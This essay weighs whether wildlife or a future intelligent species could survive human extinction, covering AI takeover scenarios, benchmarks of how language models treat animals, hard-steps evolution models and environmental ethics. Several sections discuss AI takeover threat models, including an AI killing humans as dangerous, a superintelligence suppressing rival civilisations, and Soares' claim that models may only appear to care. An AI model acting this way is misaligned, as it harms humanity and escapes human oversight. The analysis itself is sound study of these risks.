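Yudkowsky and Soares concede that conservation may lose out so often only because our technology is limited, and that richer people could keep the forest and still build the factory. If so, an AI that cared about nature as much as people do would probably save a lot of it, since doing so would use so few of its resources. The human record is therefore fairly encouraging about an AI with roughly human values, but much less informative about one whose values came from somewhere else.

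### Nature as a library, and as something to trade

An AI might find other species useful to study, because they contain working solutions to a huge number of problems in chemistry and engineering. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) suggests training models to value living systems partly for this reason, in the hope that valuing them would restrain an AI pursuing its own goals. The paper predicts that such training would reduce some of the most extreme risks, but would not make models better stewards of the planet.

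An AI that valued other species only as a source of information would have no reason to keep them alive once it had recorded that information. The AI in *AI 2027* stores every species' genome and builds over their habitats. Genomes leave out a great deal, such as the songs that birds learn from each other and the way thousands of species share a patch of soil, so an AI interested in biology might keep some living ecosystems. It would probably not need all of them. Once it had learned most of what it could from a rainforest, a few reserves might be enough, and it could lose interest in those too.

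Trade looks like a more dependable motive, since it would not require the AI to like anything. Some people hope, based on the economic law of comparative advantage, that humans could buy their sunlight from an AI. Yudkowsky explains the law with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster, and would need 26 hours working alone, while Sylvania would need 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 buns, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so even the faster producer gains.

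The calculation assumes that both countries will go on existing, so it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more from trading with Sylvania than from taking its land. Horses could still do useful work after people had cars, but often not enough to pay for their hay. Wild animals are in a worse position than horses because they can't make offers, so somebody else would have to pay on their behalf.

If all humans were dead, an AI that spared other species as part of a trade would need a trading partner other than us. Greenblatt mentions aliens whom the AI might meet later, and also *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can't communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, an AI might spare a species because it expected a distant civilisation that cared about other species to favour AIs that did so. Nobody knows whether such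 bargains would work.

Even if they did, the AI might not need to deliver a living planet. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. Stored genomes might likewise satisfy a buyer who wanted whales, since the buyer could presumably grow them from the genomes. A forest would survive in place only if somebody cared about that particular forest and would pay the AI to leave it alone.

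### How language models treat animals

Most of this dispute is about whether an AI would care slightly about living things, and researchers can at least test the AI systems that exist now. One of the earliest tests was AnimalHarmBench, released in 2025. Language models answered questions about 50 kinds of animal, and the test estimated how much their answers raised the risk of harm. Sentient Futures, which revised the test, admits in *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* that the first version had some odd results. Models lost points for helping with anything illegal, including illegal animal rescues, but the test treated factory farming as neutral because it is legal.

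The new version grades a model's reasoning on 13 criteria and gives a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.555, then 0.723 after the group Compassion in Machine Learning trained it on about 3,000 extra pieces of text. Developers can evidently change how a model talks about animals with little effort.

One question was whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar. Claude Haiku chose the boar, because wild boars are part of an ecosystem and people can breed more pigs. The grader marked this wrong, on the grounds that wildness doesn't affect how much an animal can suffer. That may be a reasonable way to test concern for animal welfare, but Haiku's reason is the kind that would lead an AI to keep a forest. An AI could score perfectly on kindness to individual animals and not care about preserving species, or the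 reverse.

Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to their views when a user argues back, in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* They ran seven models through about 1,088 conversations each. A typical conversation began with an everyday question, such as which bark collar to buy for a dog. The user then asked directly about the animal's welfare and spent three turns trying to talk the model out of its answer. The table shows how well the models held their position, from 0 (gave it up) to 1 (kept it fully).

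| Kind of animal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Companion animals | 0.602 |
| Wild animals | 0.522 |
| Farmed animals | 0.462 |
| Invertebrates | 0.396 |

This order held for all seven models and resembles people's preferences. It isn't good news for nature as a whole, since most animal species are invertebrates. The models' scores also varied widely, from 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.309 for Gemini Flash Lite. The exact scores may be unreliable, because another AI graded the models. Its marks were on average 0.27 higher than those of human experts, who hardly agreed among themselves.

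A model's actions may differ from its statements. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* (2026) tested ten models on booking holiday activities for customers who never mentioned animals. In each of 13 scenarios, the activity that best matched the request involved harm to animals, such as a bullfight in Seville or an elephant ride in Thailand. Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful option 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time, and the others between 18 and 47 per cent.

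When the researchers told the models that their employer cared about "the people, animals, and places" affected by a trip, the rates rose by an average of 48 percentage points. The models could evidently take animals into account, but mostly didn't unless their instructions mentioned them. But the harmful activity was also the one the customer seemed to want most, so a low score may partly reflect obedience to the customer.

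In *HarvestBench* (2026), nine models controlled a machine and made 7,201 decisions, some of them about whether to run over an animal or pay to avoid it. That cost brings the test closer to the situation that matters here. Results varied widely between models. When the researchers removed a passage about moral behaviour from the instructions, the models almost always ran the animals over. They also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are somebody's property. In the conversations that Luong and colleagues tested, wild animals were favoured over farmed ones, so even the ranking seems to depend on the task.

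Other tests had similar results. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that models were good at recognising statements that discriminate against animals but often treated them as morally acceptable, especially those about farmed animals. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) put questions from German environmental surveys and other sources to 31 models and found that their answers shifted toward the user's stated political views.

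Christiano's argument requires only a trace of concern, and models do express more than that in these tests. But in the booking and driving tests, the concern affected decisions mainly when the prompt called for it, and after human extinction nobody would be writing prompts. Acting on the concern in these tests also means giving up much more than a billionth of the task. A model that kills a rabbit to save fuel might still spare one if doing so used almost no extra fuel. There seems to be no published test with a sacrifice that small.

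It's also unclear how much tests of today's models reveal about a superintelligence. *Beyond the greenwash* points out that a score for behaviour doesn't show how deeply a disposition is rooted in the model. A later system would have different training and might revise its own values. In a comment under his 2023 post, Soares argued that a model's ability to predict how a caring person would sound is weak evidence that it cares. Even if it did care, he would expect it to care about things that merely correlate with what we value, and to pursue those instead once it had the power to separate the two. For example, a chatbot's affection for animals might become a taste for cute pictures in a superintelligence. So the tests make it less surprising that an AI might care a little about living things, but they don't show whether it would keep caring.

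### The odds if everyone is dead

plex's figure of under 0.1 per cent for nature's survival, and the 1 per cent that a critic offered in reply, both assume that every human is dead. The critic admitted that the higher figure was partly general uncertainty, not a firm belief that plex's number was too small. But if an AI wiped out *most* humans, the critic put nature's chances in the tens of per cent.

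If an AI spared a few people, beetles and other species would be much more likely to survive too, even if those people did nothing to protect them. Most of the reasons an AI might have for sparing nature are also reasons to spare at least some humans, so human survivors would be evidence that the AI had such reasons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 possible takeovers in which an AI kills most people. In 300 of them, the AI cares a little about living things, so it preserves nature, and in 290 of those it also keeps some people alive. In the other 700, it cares about neither nature nor people, and both die out. Nature therefore survives in 30 per cent of all the takeovers. But humans die out in 710 cases, and nature survives in only 10 of those, or 1.4 per cent. The second percentage is lower because it leaves out 290 of the 300 AIs that cared about living things.

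In the 10 remaining cases, other species outlive humans. The critic described an AI that placed some value on conservation but could not reliably take power without driving humans extinct. It would kill humans because they were dangerous and spare wildlife that posed no threat. plex allows for a similar case, in which an AI happens to value nature for its own sake but not people, and for cases in which humans misuse AI to cause the catastrophe. Both consider such outcomes unlikely.

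Neither of them calculated the gap between 0.1 and 1 per cent, so its size shouldn't be taken too seriously. They agree about the direction, and their reasoning seems sound. The critic also suspects that many people who talk about human extinction from AI are really picturing a world with a few survivors. Someone who hears that nature has a fair chance after an AI takeover, and takes comfort in that when thinking about extinction, may be relying on odds that don't apply to extinction.

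### Nature reserves in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has also described a future in which nature does very well. Its *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by ten years, until 2040. Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

By 2036 in the scenario, robots run enormous mines and factories in special industrial zones, and many people live in tall new developments surrounded by nature. The other 99 per cent of the world consists of "Historic & Nature Preserves", and the robot economy is moving most of its activity into space to protect them.

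The protected 99 per cent includes less wild land than the figure suggests. The preserves include Paris and New York, and are supposed to look about the same as they did in 2025. The plan seems mainly meant to stop further damage, and much of the protected area could be suburbs and farmland.

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* says the scenario never explains who would do the constant upkeep that old buildings and national parks need, or who would decide whose neighbourhood becomes a factory. One commenter was less worried, and guessed that even an early superintelligence would need at most 1 per cent of the planet's surface, and probably far less. Upkeep would also matter less in a world without people. If nobody looked after Yosemite, the paths would disappear, but most of the trees would survive.

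*AI 2040* is fiction and can't prove that such rapid growth would leave 99 per cent of the world alone, but it shows that people who take explosive growth seriously see no physical reason it must ruin the Earth. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI covers the planet with laboratories and data centres, while in *AI 2040* the factories stay inside their zones because humans are still in charge and enough of them want to preserve Yosemite.

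## Whether another intelligent species could evolve

The animals that outlived us might matter because their descendants could one day build a civilisation, giving intelligent life from Earth a second chance at the long future that humans had lost. These descendants would be a new species with some of our abilities, since the chance of the human genome evolving twice is effectively zero.

### What a second chance would be worth

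Harling (2020) argued in *X-risks to all life v. to humans* that a catastrophe's effect on other species matters because it changes the chance that intelligent life will evolve again. Harling thought people should ask how likely an event is to prevent a great future for anyone from Earth, instead of how likely it is to end humanity, as they tend to do. The Oxford moral philosopher William MacAskill also discusses whether intelligent life could evolve again in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and thinks we can't rely on it.

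Harling illustrated the method with made-up numbers for two threats, an engineered germ that infects only people and an asteroid that kills every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. In the example, the germ has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity over the next century and the asteroid a 0.01 per cent chance, so the germ is 100 times as likely to cause human extinction. Harling also assumed that intelligence would fail to return in 70 per cent of cases after the germ and 95 per cent after the asteroid. The chance of losing intelligence permanently is then 0.7 per cent from the germ and 0.0095 per cent from the asteroid, so the germ is only about 74 times as likely to cause that loss.

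A reader pointed out that Harling's disasters killed only 99 per cent of people, which would leave 78 million alive, more than the population of the Roman Empire. An asteroid impact that killed everyone, despite their food stores and technology, would have to be much worse for other species than the one that killed the dinosaurs. The chance that another intelligent species would evolve after such an impact may therefore be lower than Harling's 5 per cent.

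A simple formula captures the argument. Let *V* be the value of the future that humanity would have had, *p* the chance that another technological species evolves, and *f* the worth of that species' future as a fraction of ours. On average the successor would make up *p* × *f* × *V*, so human extinction loses

*V*(1 − *pf*).

Tonn (2007) made a similar comparison in *Futures Sustainability*. He multiplied the chance that new intelligent life would evolve by the chance that it would avoid its own extinction. Life on Earth would have better prospects without us only if the result was higher than the chance that humans survive, and Tonn thought it was lower.

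The table uses Harling's guesses for *p* after a pandemic and after an asteroid impact. For *f*, it uses both the 0.7 that the 2021 proposal on the reach of catastrophes assigned to a successor from Earth and a much more pessimistic 0.1.

| Catastrophe | *p* | Loss if *f* = 0.7 | Loss if *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills only humans | 0.3 | 0.79 *V* | 0.97 *V* |
| Large asteroid | 0.05 | 0.965 *V* | 0.995 *V* |
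| Superintelligence that keeps control | About 0 | *V* | *V* |

With the more optimistic value of *f*, the superintelligence is about 1.27 times as bad as the pandemic. The gap is much bigger in the 2021 proposal because it assumes that another species would succeed, in effect setting *p* to 1.

The chance is close to zero in the last row even if the AI spares other species. An AI that was fond of wildlife could keep every ape on Earth and still stop their descendants from building a civilisation. It would have good reason to, since that civilisation might build a rival AI. The chance of a successor therefore depends on no AI staying in control. If an AI killed everyone with a germ and then broke down for lack of power, *p* would be about the same as after extinction from any other pandemic.

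*V* is the same in every row, so the argument only reduces the loss by a fraction. *Are existential risks just about humanity* concludes that the possibility of other moral agents should make little practical difference to how much we value preventing existential catastrophes. That seems right if *p* is 0.3, because a 21 per cent discount is small compared with the uncertainty about how likely the catastrophes are, but it would be wrong if *p* and *f* were both close to 1.

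### How long the Earth has left

Another intelligent species would have to evolve before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Ord told Big Think that complex life probably has only about 500 million years before the planet gets too hot. Most published estimates of how long land plants will survive are higher.

The Sun is slowly getting brighter. As Earth warms, chemical weathering of rocks speeds up and removes more carbon dioxide from the air, and eventually too little would remain for plants to grow. Caldeira and Kasting calculated in 1992 that this would happen in about 0.9 billion years. According to *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024), Ozaki and Reinhard's 2021 work on the future of atmospheric oxygen implies 1.0 to 1.3 billion years for land plants. The 2024 paper lists twelve earlier estimates, and all but one fall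 between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years.

Graham and colleagues think plants could last longer, up to 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. Recent data suggest that weathering speeds up less with temperature than modellers had assumed. Plants also speed up weathering, partly because their roots release carbon dioxide into the soil. As plants decline, this effect weakens, so carbon dioxide falls more slowly and may rise again for a time. In these simulations, the last plants die from heat rather than from a lack of carbon dioxide.

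The longest estimates assume that some plants can live at 65°C. This limit comes from a grass near hot springs that survives such heat around its roots when it carries a particular fungus infected with a particular virus. With the usual limit of 50°C, Graham and colleagues' estimates are up to a few hundred million years shorter.

Even if the last plants survive that long, a technological species might not. In both main simulations, plants that use the most common type of photosynthesis, including nearly all trees, die out within 500 to 800 million years. After 1.6 billion years, the average temperature in the longer-lasting simulation is about 54°C. Large parts of the Earth would become too hot for placental mammals long before then.

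Low oxygen could also limit a successor species. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and that an open fire needs about 88 per cent. A modest fall in oxygen could therefore leave a species enough to breathe but not enough to make the fires it needs to smelt metal. Between 500 million and a billion years seems a reasonable guess for how long a successor would have.

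### From time to probability

That is a long time compared with the 66 million years between the death of the dinosaurs and the appearance of humans. If technological species arise at a constant average rate, with an average wait of *M* years, the chance that at least one appears in the next *R* years is 1 − e^(−*R*/*M*).

In one calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum, the chance that intelligence would fail to recover from another dinosaur-killing impact is 0.0513 per cent, assuming that recovery takes 66 million years on average and that 500 million years remain. The table shows how much this chance changes if the average wait is longer.

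| Average wait | Chance with 500 million years left | With 1 billion | With 1.86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 million years | 99.95% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 500 million years | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 5 billion years | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 100 billion years | 0.5% | 1% | 1.8% |

Differing estimates of the Earth's remaining lifetime change *p* by a factor of less than four, while differing estimates of the average wait can take it from near certainty to almost zero. Losing the large animals might have only a small effect. If the average wait is 5 billion years and an asteroid sets evolution back 66 million years, *p* falls only from 9.5 to 8.3 per cent. The loss would matter much more if some of the animals that died, such as chimpanzees, were unusually close to developing technology.

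Our own history gives us only one example of how long intelligent life takes to evolve, and we could not have observed a history in which it never did. Even if intelligent life almost never evolves, any beings who ask about it will find that it evolved in their own past.

### Hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of human evolution is odd. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's life, yet the time evolution takes to produce intelligent beings has no obvious connection to the time a star takes to burn its fuel. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two times were similar. If evolution usually needed much less time than the Sun allows, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth.

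Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star keeps a planet habitable. Most planets would therefore never produce it, and on the rare planets that do, it would probably appear late in the habitable period. He explained the long wait by *hard steps*, evolutionary transitions so unlikely that each would be expected to take longer than the habitable period.

The number of hard steps determines how much habitable time should be left after the last one. If a step takes 100 billion years on average and a planet is habitable for only 5 billion, the step will probably never happen there. If it does, it is about equally likely to happen in any century, because the chance hardly changes over 5 billion years.

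Now suppose that intelligence requires *n* of these steps in a fixed order, and consider only the planets where all of them happened within the habitable period *T*. The dates of the steps will be scattered like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, and the last gap is the time left after intelligence appears. All the gaps have the same average length, so the expected time left is *T*/(*n* + 1). (To see why, imagine dropping *n* + 1 points at random on a circle. The arcs between them are alike on average, and cutting the circle at one of the points turns it into the line.)

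Calculus gives the same result. The chance that all *n* hard steps have happened by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ, so the average finishing time is *nT*/(*n* + 1), where *T* is the length of the habitable period. On average, one hard step should therefore leave half of that period remaining, and four should leave a fifth.

Carter originally assumed the Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years, so he proposed one or two hard steps. After climate models cut the remaining time to about a billion years, he reconsidered the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Graham and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by dividing the time intelligence took to evolve by the time left. The Earth has had water for about 4.4 billion years, so a remaining billion years implies between four and five steps, while 1.86 billion implies only 2.4. These estimates are very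 uncertain because they rely on a single planet. One analysis found that even twelve steps would be statistically compatible with our history.

The formula for the time left doesn't include the average wait for each step. A planet where each step usually takes 100 billion years and one where each takes 100 trillion should both have *T*/(*n* + 1) left, if intelligence appears at all. So the timing might indicate how many steps were hard, but not how hard they were, which *p* depends on.

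In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate how long major evolutionary transitions usually take. They used the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. Before looking at the dates, they gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time between a few minutes and 10 billion billion years. They then corrected for the fact that we could not have observed an Earth where intelligence never evolved. In their versions with three or four transitions, at least 99 per cent of the resulting weight was on rates that gave intelligence less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the Earth's lifetime.

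This result depends heavily on the range of waits assumed at the start. The fossil dates are evidence against waits much shorter than the ones we see, but they fit a wait of 100 billion years and a wait of 100 trillion equally well. Each tenfold extension of the top of the range therefore adds about the same weight to failure. In the version with three transitions, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to cap every wait at about 40 billion years to put even a tenth of the weight on rates that gave intelligence a better than 10 per cent chance of evolving. They consider such a cap unrealistic because some transitions might require a very rare combination of events.

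Some people also object, on philosophical grounds, that our existence is itself evidence for a universe with many observers. If so, it is much more likely that intelligence evolves easily, which reverses the conclusion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this but point out that the same reasoning supports almost any theory, however bizarre, that posits enough observers. Philosophers haven't settled the matter.

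For re-evolution, though, the biggest limitation of these estimates is that they cover everything from a lifeless planet to human beings. Most of that evolution would not need to happen again if only humans went extinct. If the hard steps were the origin of life and the complex cell, surviving animals such as mice would already be past them, and a successor might be likely even if life elsewhere were extremely rare. The lack of any sign of alien civilisations doesn't help much either, because astronomers have searched only a small fraction of the possible signals, and we could not tell even from an empty galaxy which step was hard.

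So *p* depends mainly on the last step, from clever animals to a species that builds machines. Every list of hard steps that Mills and colleagues surveyed includes the origin of humans. If the lists are right, surviving animals would face at least one step that would usually take longer than the Earth has left.

### The case against hard steps

Mills and colleagues, who study how life and the Earth's surface have changed together, doubt that there were any hard steps. Their main objection is that Carter overlooked an obvious reason why humans may have evolved late. For most of its history, the Earth had too little oxygen for them. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed.

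They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. The ancestors of plants turned a captured bacterium into a permanent part of the cell that makes food from sunlight. Biologists long thought this step was unique, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three species descended from it that live this way. If those species had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have known about them. Other steps may look unique because the first species to take them left no room for another to do the same.

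Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our relatives, and that our ancestors then drove the other intelligent species to extinction. Researchers dispute whether our ancestors did this to the Neanderthals. If humans have been suppressing rivals, our extinction would remove the main obstacle to another intelligent species evolving.

But for most of the past 400 million years, there was enough oxygen and, as far as anyone knows, no technological species in the way, and still none appeared until very recently. (Mills and colleagues note that an industrial civilisation from the very distant past might have left no recognisable trace, but there is no evidence of one.) If the average wait were 66 million years, the chance of waiting at least 400 million would be only about 0.2 per cent. So the average wait was probably hundreds of millions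 of years or more. It could be shorter now, because many of today's animals have much larger brains than any that lived 400 million years ago.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the oxygen objection by assuming that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land, and that vertebrates could not live on land until there was enough oxygen. This made rapid evolution look more likely, but more than 60 per cent of the probability was still on rates at which intelligence had less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. As before, much of this result comes from the enormous range of waiting times they allowed at the start.

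Mills and colleagues say their alternative to hard steps does not disprove them. Telescopes may eventually help decide between the two, because if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old planets like Earth. Finding them would still not show that animals often go on to develop technology.

### The candidates

Chimpanzees seem the species best placed to replace us, since their ancestors split from ours only millions of years ago. But great apes are also the animals most at risk from human diseases, so chimpanzees would be among the species least likely to survive a pandemic that killed all humans, even though that kind of disaster would do the least harm to wildlife in general.

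If the apes died too, baboons might evolve into another intelligent species. Scientific American's *Who Might Replace Us?* reports Alan Weisman's argument that they have large brains and, like our ancestors, adapted to savannas as Africa's forests shrank. The same pressures might not necessarily have the same result, since baboons have lived on savannas for a long time without developing farming.

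Other candidates are much more distantly related to us. Crows make and use tools, dolphins solve problems, and octopuses escape from enclosures. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny worm, so octopus intelligence evolved separately from ours. Eyes have evolved separately about 40 times. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris takes such examples as evidence that separate lineages tend to evolve the same traits, and he thinks a self-aware, intelligent species is a likely outcome of evolution.

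Big Think describes an even closer case of repeated evolution. Rails, a family of ground-living birds, flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra and lost the ability to fly. After a flood wiped them out and the sea receded, more rails arrived from Madagascar and also became flightless. But both groups started from nearly the same ancestor and only had to lose an ability. After human extinction, no early humans would be left to evolve into a similar species.

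The biologist Ernst Mayr estimated that only one of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth has evolved our kind of intelligence. This makes the odds look worse than they are, because most of those species had no realistic chance. A fairer comparison would include only social animals that have large brains and can handle objects, and there have been far fewer of those. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied to Mayr that many separate paths to intelligence could add up to a good chance even if each was very unlikely.

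An animal's body and habitat can limit its use of tools. An octopus can't light a fire under water, and a crow has only its beak and feet to work with. Language may be even harder to evolve than tool use. Some researchers think it developed gradually, as the eye did, because each improvement helped its speakers. Others think it appeared suddenly, as a by-product of other changes. If it needed an unlikely combination of mutations, clever animals could live on Earth for another 500 million years without acquiring it.

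Evolution is not directed toward intelligence. Large brains use a lot of energy, and animals that have them take years to raise. According to an article in The Conversation, other animals have dominated the Earth without anything like our intelligence. Sharks and crocodiles have done well for a very long time with modest brains.

Ord calls re-evolution a "safety net" but thinks the chance is much smaller than people imagine. Big Think's own article later calls the return of intelligence an "overwhelmingly safe bet", which is hard to reconcile with his view. Another contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thought re-evolution more likely than not after a biological catastrophe, but no more than 90 per cent likely. The evidence doesn't justify confidence in any of these figures. The animals' head start makes a successor far more likely than the full chain of hard steps would suggest, but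 *p* could still be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to over 50 per cent.

### What the successors would be like

A successor civilisation might not share any of our values. Mammals care for their young, and some seem distressed when others are hurt, so a species descended from apes or dogs might have feelings we could recognise as kindness. It is harder to guess what the descendants of crows would feel, and harder still for those of octopuses, which mostly live alone.

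Any species that builds a civilisation would have to cooperate and teach what it knows, which probably requires some trust and fairness. But a species can cooperate well and still treat outsiders terribly, as humans often have. If the successors filled the future with suffering, *f* would be negative and their arrival would make our extinction worse. With *p* at 0.3 and *f* at −0.5, the loss rises to 1.15 *V*.

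They might also do better than us. Under this formula, human extinction would be an improvement only if *pf* exceeded 1. With *p* at 0.3, their future would have to be more than 3.3 times as valuable as ours. Someone with a low opinion of humanity might believe that, but they would need a reason to expect so much more from an unknown species.

The successors would also have to survive. They would probably develop nuclear weapons, engineered germs and AI, as we did. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe for humanity in the next hundred years at about one in six. In the formula, *f* has to account for the chance that the successors fail. If their future would be 0.7 times as good as ours but they had an even chance of reaching it, *f* would be 0.35. This estimate matters only if humanity has died out, perhaps by its own doing, and that would be some evidence that technological species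 tend to destroy themselves.

Evidence that raises *p* is also some evidence that advanced AI is easier to build, because if evolution can readily produce human-level intelligence from other animals, engineers may find it easier to produce in machines. Easier development would increase the danger to us now and to any species that came later, which is another reason easy re-evolution would be a mixed blessing. A successor that lost control of its own AI would probably be the last intelligent species to evolve on Earth, however much time the planet had left.

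Humans could try to improve their successors' chances by leaving them advice. Christiano (2018), in *Sending a message to the future*, estimated that a programme of carefully chosen messages would cost about $10 million and make extinctions not caused by AI about one three-hundredth less bad. In the pandemic example, that would mean raising *f* from 0.70 to about 0.71, perhaps by warning the successors about a technology that had caused human extinction. Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, imagine intelligent life evolving many millions of years after us, so the message would have to last that long and make sense to readers who know no human language. After an extinction caused by AI, which the estimate excludes, a superintelligence still in control would probably be the only one left to read the message.

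## The view that nature has value without humans

Whales and forests might make human extinction less bad even if nothing intelligent evolved from them. If they have intrinsic value, a world that contains them is better than a lifeless one, even if no one is there to use or admire it. Environmental philosophers have defended this idea since the 1970s, mostly to explain why people should protect nature now.

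### The last man

The best-known argument comes from Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, traces it to a paper Routley presented in 1973. Routley imagined the last person alive after the collapse of the world system, who kills every animal and plant he can reach. He may do it painlessly, and no human will ever miss them. Routley thought this would still be wrong.

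Routley was attacking a principle he found throughout Western ethics, that people may do as they like as long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man harms no other human, and the animals don't suffer. If he still acts wrongly, the principle is false or at least incomplete.

This doesn't show that nature has intrinsic value, and Lamb points out that the 1973 paper never mentions it. Routley tentatively suggested a smaller revision, which would also forbid acts that *would* harm other people if there were any, but he thought it inadequate. By 1980 he and Val Routley (later Val Plumwood) had gone further and concluded that the last man does wrong because he destroys things of value.

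Routley also described a large last generation made infertile by radiation. They humanely kill all the wild animals and fish, and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They may have good reasons, such as meeting reasonable needs or keeping busy so they worry less about their coming extinction. Routley still thought they behaved badly. This claim is bolder than the claim about the last man, because it implies that nature's survival can matter more than some real benefits to the last humans.

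### Two worlds that nobody sees

Seventy years earlier, the English philosopher G. E. Moore had used a similar example against Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to aim to produce natural beauty that no human could ever contemplate. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore imagines one world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and another that is a single heap of filth. No human has ever seen or could ever see either world. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. He added that if we could achieve nothing better, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

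Moore's example is more relevant than Routley's to the claim that other species' survival would be a consolation, because it compares two worlds regardless of whether anyone has acted badly. A person who agrees with Moore has a reason to prefer the extinction of humans alone to the loss of the whole biosphere.

The reason may be very weak, though. Moore granted that the beautiful world would be even better if people were there to enjoy it. Elsewhere in the book, he called the value of beauty's mere existence "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. Lamb records that Moore later stopped believing it had even that small value. By 1942, Moore held that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience, which is close to Schell's view that beauty goes to waste without a beholder. But a world with whales would still contain experiences,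 so it could contain some good even on Moore's later view, if a whale counts as somebody.

### Organisms, species and sentient animals

People who think nature has intrinsic value disagree about which parts have it. The American philosopher Paul Taylor thought that every individual organism has a good of its own and that all organisms have equal worth. In his view, species and ecosystems, which are not themselves alive, have no such worth.

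In *Respect for Nature*, Taylor (1986) argues that the rest of life would probably benefit from our extinction. Habitat destruction would stop, forests would recover, and lakes and oceans would slowly become clean. If we could speak for the Earth's community of life, he writes, we would most likely greet the end of the human epoch with a hearty "Good riddance!" This is a claim about what other organisms would gain, and it doesn't imply that Taylor thought the deaths of eight billion people would be good overall, since in his view each person has as much worth as any other organism.

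Gene Spitler objected that if all living things had equal worth, killing insects and wildflowers would be as bad as killing humans. Taylor rejected this criticism in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983) and defended his outlook as reasonable. Many people would still find equal worth very hard to accept, and it would be even harder to accept for anyone who wants to add up the worth of whatever survives.

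Holmes Rolston, another American philosopher, also found value in individual organisms but gave much more weight to species. When a wolf kills an elk, the elk suffers, but the species may benefit because the surviving elk are harder to catch. In *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value* (1994), he treats an individual as a temporary carrier of a form of life that can last far longer. He thought a species usually matters more than a single specimen partly because extinction destroys genetic possibilities (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Environmental Ethics*, 2002). He valued ecosystems too, because they generate new kinds of life.

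J. Baird Callicott also defends species and ecological communities, but he explains their value differently. In *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, he tells the story of Edwin Pister, a California fishery biologist who helped win a US Supreme Court case for the Devil's Hole pupfish. When people asked Pister what good this thumb-sized fish was, with no obvious use, he eventually learned to reply, "What good are you?" Callicott takes this to show that we can value a fish for its own sake, much as we value ourselves. But he thinks the fish has this value only if somebody values it.

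The philosopher Peter Singer holds that sentience is what matters. Rolston quotes his view that where a living thing can't feel, "there is nothing to be taken into account". On this view, a forest matters because of the animals that live in it. An article published by the Institute of Art and Ideas similarly questions whether a diversity of species is valuable in itself. It argues that the most compelling reason to worry about extinction is the harm that individual animals usually suffer as their species dies out.

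Robin Attfield's 1981 variation on the last man argument tests whether something must be sentient to have value. As described in *Vain yksi heistä selviytyi*, a Finnish thesis on the argument (Kaarlaakso, 2025), a nuclear war has killed every other sentient being, and the last man has a few minutes to live. Attfield thought it would be wrong for the man to cut down the last elm, which could otherwise save its species, but not wrong to destroy all the raw materials from which diamonds are made. He concluded that plants matter but that variety alone does not.

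In Mary Anne Warren's 1983 version of the last man case, a laboratory virus is killing all the animals, and a second virus, if released, would kill all the plants after the last animal had died. Warren thinks it would be better not to release the second virus. If she is right, plants seem to have value even when no creature will ever feel anything again. Many people would probably agree with her, but less firmly than they condemn the original last man. If so, much of the horror at what he does comes from the killing of animals.

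### Whales, cockroaches or microbes

How much consolation nature's survival could offer depends on which species survive. The table shows what these theories imply about three possible worlds, although the theories' defenders did not discuss those worlds in these terms.

| Where the value lies | Whales and forests | Cockroaches and grass | Only microbes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every organism equally (Taylor) | Very high | Very high | Perhaps still very high |
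| Species and ecosystems (Rolston) | Very high | Lower, but new species could evolve | Low |
| Whatever valuers care about for its own sake (Callicott) | High, since many people love them | Low | Close to none |
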